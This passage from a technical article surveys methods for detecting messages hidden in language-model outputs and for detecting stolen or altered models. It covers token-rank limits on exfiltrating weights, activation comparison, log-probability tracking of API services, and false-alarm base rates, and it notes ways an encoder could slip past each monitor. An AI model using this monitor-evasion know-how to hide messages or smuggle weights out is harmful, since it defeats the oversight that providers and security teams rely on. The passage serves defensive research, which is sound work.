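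Rinberg and colleagues reduce this loss by also checking where a suspicious token ranks among the model's raw scores. If the monitor accepts a suspicious token only when it is among the eight most likely, that token can carry at most 3 bits. Almost all honestly generated tokens rank high enough to pass, so the rule adds few false alarms.

With this rule, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's outgoing data for hidden information. The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. At the traffic level the researchers assume, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

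The bound applies only to information in the text. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the records, predict which replies the company will check, or use other signals such as the timing of replies. The measured values also depend on the prompts. An attacker might find prompts that produce more near ties, and the researchers leave open how many bits this could add.

### Comparing numbers inside the model

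If the provider cooperates, the monitor can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its token scores. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the monitor each use the same random matrix to compress thousands of activations at a token into a short list of, for example, 8 or 32 numbers. The monitor then measures the distance between the two lists.

An altered model's activations differ slightly even when it outputs the expected token, so every token provides evidence. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when they allowed at most 1% false alarms. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. The test doesn't require the seed.

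But activations don't show how the program drew the tokens. A server can compute the correct activations for any text, even text a person wrote. An encoder that uses the reference model and replaces only the random numbers therefore passes the activation test, though Token-DiFR detects it. The activation test does catch wrong weights and wrong precision, and even a perfect hiding scheme cannot compensate for those.

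### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens with each reply, which lets a user monitor the service without owning a copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working model services on OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many providers, and 23% returned log-probabilities.

The test sends a prompt that consists of the single letter "x" and asks for one token. It repeats this ten times, and ten more times at a later date or at another service. Rounding errors make the log-probabilities vary between requests, so the test averages them separately for each token. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two groups and $m$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

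$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

To decide whether $S$ is unusually large, the test repeatedly shuffles the twenty replies into two random groups and recalculates $S$. If only a few of these groupings produce a value as large as the original, the service has probably changed.

On the 290 altered models, this test had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.67 for the comparison of texts. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, and it reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted only one weight in 1,024. The alterations did not include quantization. All the tests had trouble detecting LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

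Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they may have missed small changes.

They had no independent record of what happened. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a new tokenizer.

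A censor cannot apply the test to a suspicious text, because the text comes without log-probabilities, but can use it to keep the reference up to date. If the provider replaces its model and the censor keeps comparing texts with the old one, everyone who uses the service will appear to deviate. An encoder with a downloaded copy of the old model has the opposite problem, because its texts no longer match the innocent ones.

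The log-probabilities here are computed at temperature 1, before the program draws a token, so you can't tell from them what temperature a user set or whether the random numbers came from a message.

### Text from 64-bit arithmetic

The 64-bit arithmetic that Bauer and colleagues proposed can reveal the encoder. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman's monitor calculates the probability of each comment under a BF16 copy and a 64-bit copy of the model, then adds up the log-ratios of these probabilities over many comments. With enough comments from a 64-bit encoder, the total differs enough from what BF16 text would produce for the monitor to reject BF16 at the 5% significance level.

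The test needs many comments because 64-bit text differs from BF16 text only in lacking the rounding errors. In related tests, switching the decoder from BF16 to 32-bit numbers changed 0.9% to 1.4% of the tokens selected with the same random numbers. This implies a total variation distance of about 0.5% to 1.4% per token. If 64-bit numbers behave similarly, the earlier limit of 15,000 tokens applies for a distance of 1%, and it rises to 60,000 for 0.5%. With comments of about 150 tokens, the average length in Fleshman's detection tests, the test would need at most 100 comments for a distance of 1% and 400 for 0.5%. At the lowest divergence possible for a distance of 1%, the AUC for a single comment would be about 0.57.

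This estimate assumes that the monitor's BF16 copy makes the same rounding errors as the system that writes innocent texts. If the errors were unrelated, that copy would fit both kinds of text slightly worse than the 64-bit copy does, by almost the same amount. The average log-ratio would then be nearly the same for both, and the test would fail.

### The reference is a band of distributions

A model's probabilities vary because a busy server's rounding errors depend on other people's requests, and because providers use different GPUs and software. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities at each position as a random draw from a distribution over distributions. If the frequency of each variant were known, the monitor could average them into one reference distribution. The frequencies are usually unknown, so the monitor has to treat a range of distributions as honest.

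A band of honest distributions makes every deviation harder to detect, because the monitor has to rule out the honest distribution nearest to the encoder's. Suppose honest computers give the first of two tokens a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, depending on their set-up. The monitor cannot detect an encoder that gives it 0.505 from any amount of text, because that value is inside the band. If the encoder gives it 0.53, the monitor needs about 3,700 tokens to distinguish it from the edge of the band at 0.51, compared with about 1,700 if the only reference were 0.5.

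The band of honest variation can be wider than the deviation the monitor is meant to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in BF16 with different software, the average departure was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights. They left this honest run out of their main baseline and argued that users must decide which differences they accept. The AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights on this model depends on that exclusion. Even with the same software, one honest run on an A100 had an average departure of 0.02, equal to that of the 8-bit cache.

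A test meant to detect something else can also react to the GPU. With Activation-DiFR, the run with the wrong seed had an AUC of 0.85 from a single token, although the seed does not affect how the model processes a given text. The honest baseline mixed several set-ups, while each suspicious run came from only one, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that detectors can pick up such hardware differences. With false alarms limited to 1%, the result fell to 0.51, close to guessing.

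The table shows how strong the evidence is for each kind of change.

| Change | Evidence for detecting it | What the monitor must hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Chauvin and colleagues: one step of fine-tuning, from ten one-token replies before and after; 37 suspected changes at deployed services, none confirmed | Log-probabilities from the service |
| 4-bit weights | Karvonen and colleagues: AUC of 0.9993 with 300 tokens, or 0.977 with at most 1% false alarms | Text, prompt, weights, settings and seed |
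| 4-bit weights | Karvonen and colleagues: AUC of 0.9997 with two tokens | Text, prompt, weights and the provider's activations |
| 8-bit weights | Karvonen and colleagues: a few thousand tokens | Text, prompt, weights, settings and seed |
| Different GPU | Usually part of the honest band; on one model, departures as large as those of an 8-bit cache | Text, prompt, weights, settings and seed |
| 64-bit arithmetic instead of BF16 | Fleshman: detectable over many comments | Text, prompts and both versions of the model |
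| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Karvonen and colleagues: a few thousand tokens on two models; on the third, AUC of only 0.77 with 10,000 tokens against mixed honest hardware | Text, prompt, weights, settings and seed |

### A deviation is not proof of a message

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 at temperature 0, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's was close to an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. The other three deviated more. Two of them used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A monitor who treated such deviations as evidence of hidden messages would have wrongly suspected ordinary customers of these three providers.

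Even a test that never makes a mistake will flag mostly innocent accounts if innocent deviations are much more common than hidden messages. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts use a quantized copy for ordinary reasons, and 100 others use one to hide messages. A perfect test for quantization would flag 5,100 accounts, of which only about 2% hide messages. It would also miss any encoder that uses the provider's own system without changing its probabilities.

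A mismatch with a known seed is stronger evidence because it has few innocent causes. But it also occurs when a program uses its random numbers in a different order or a bug loses the seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore say their system detects software faults as well as leaks, and they leave large discrepancies for a security team to investigate.
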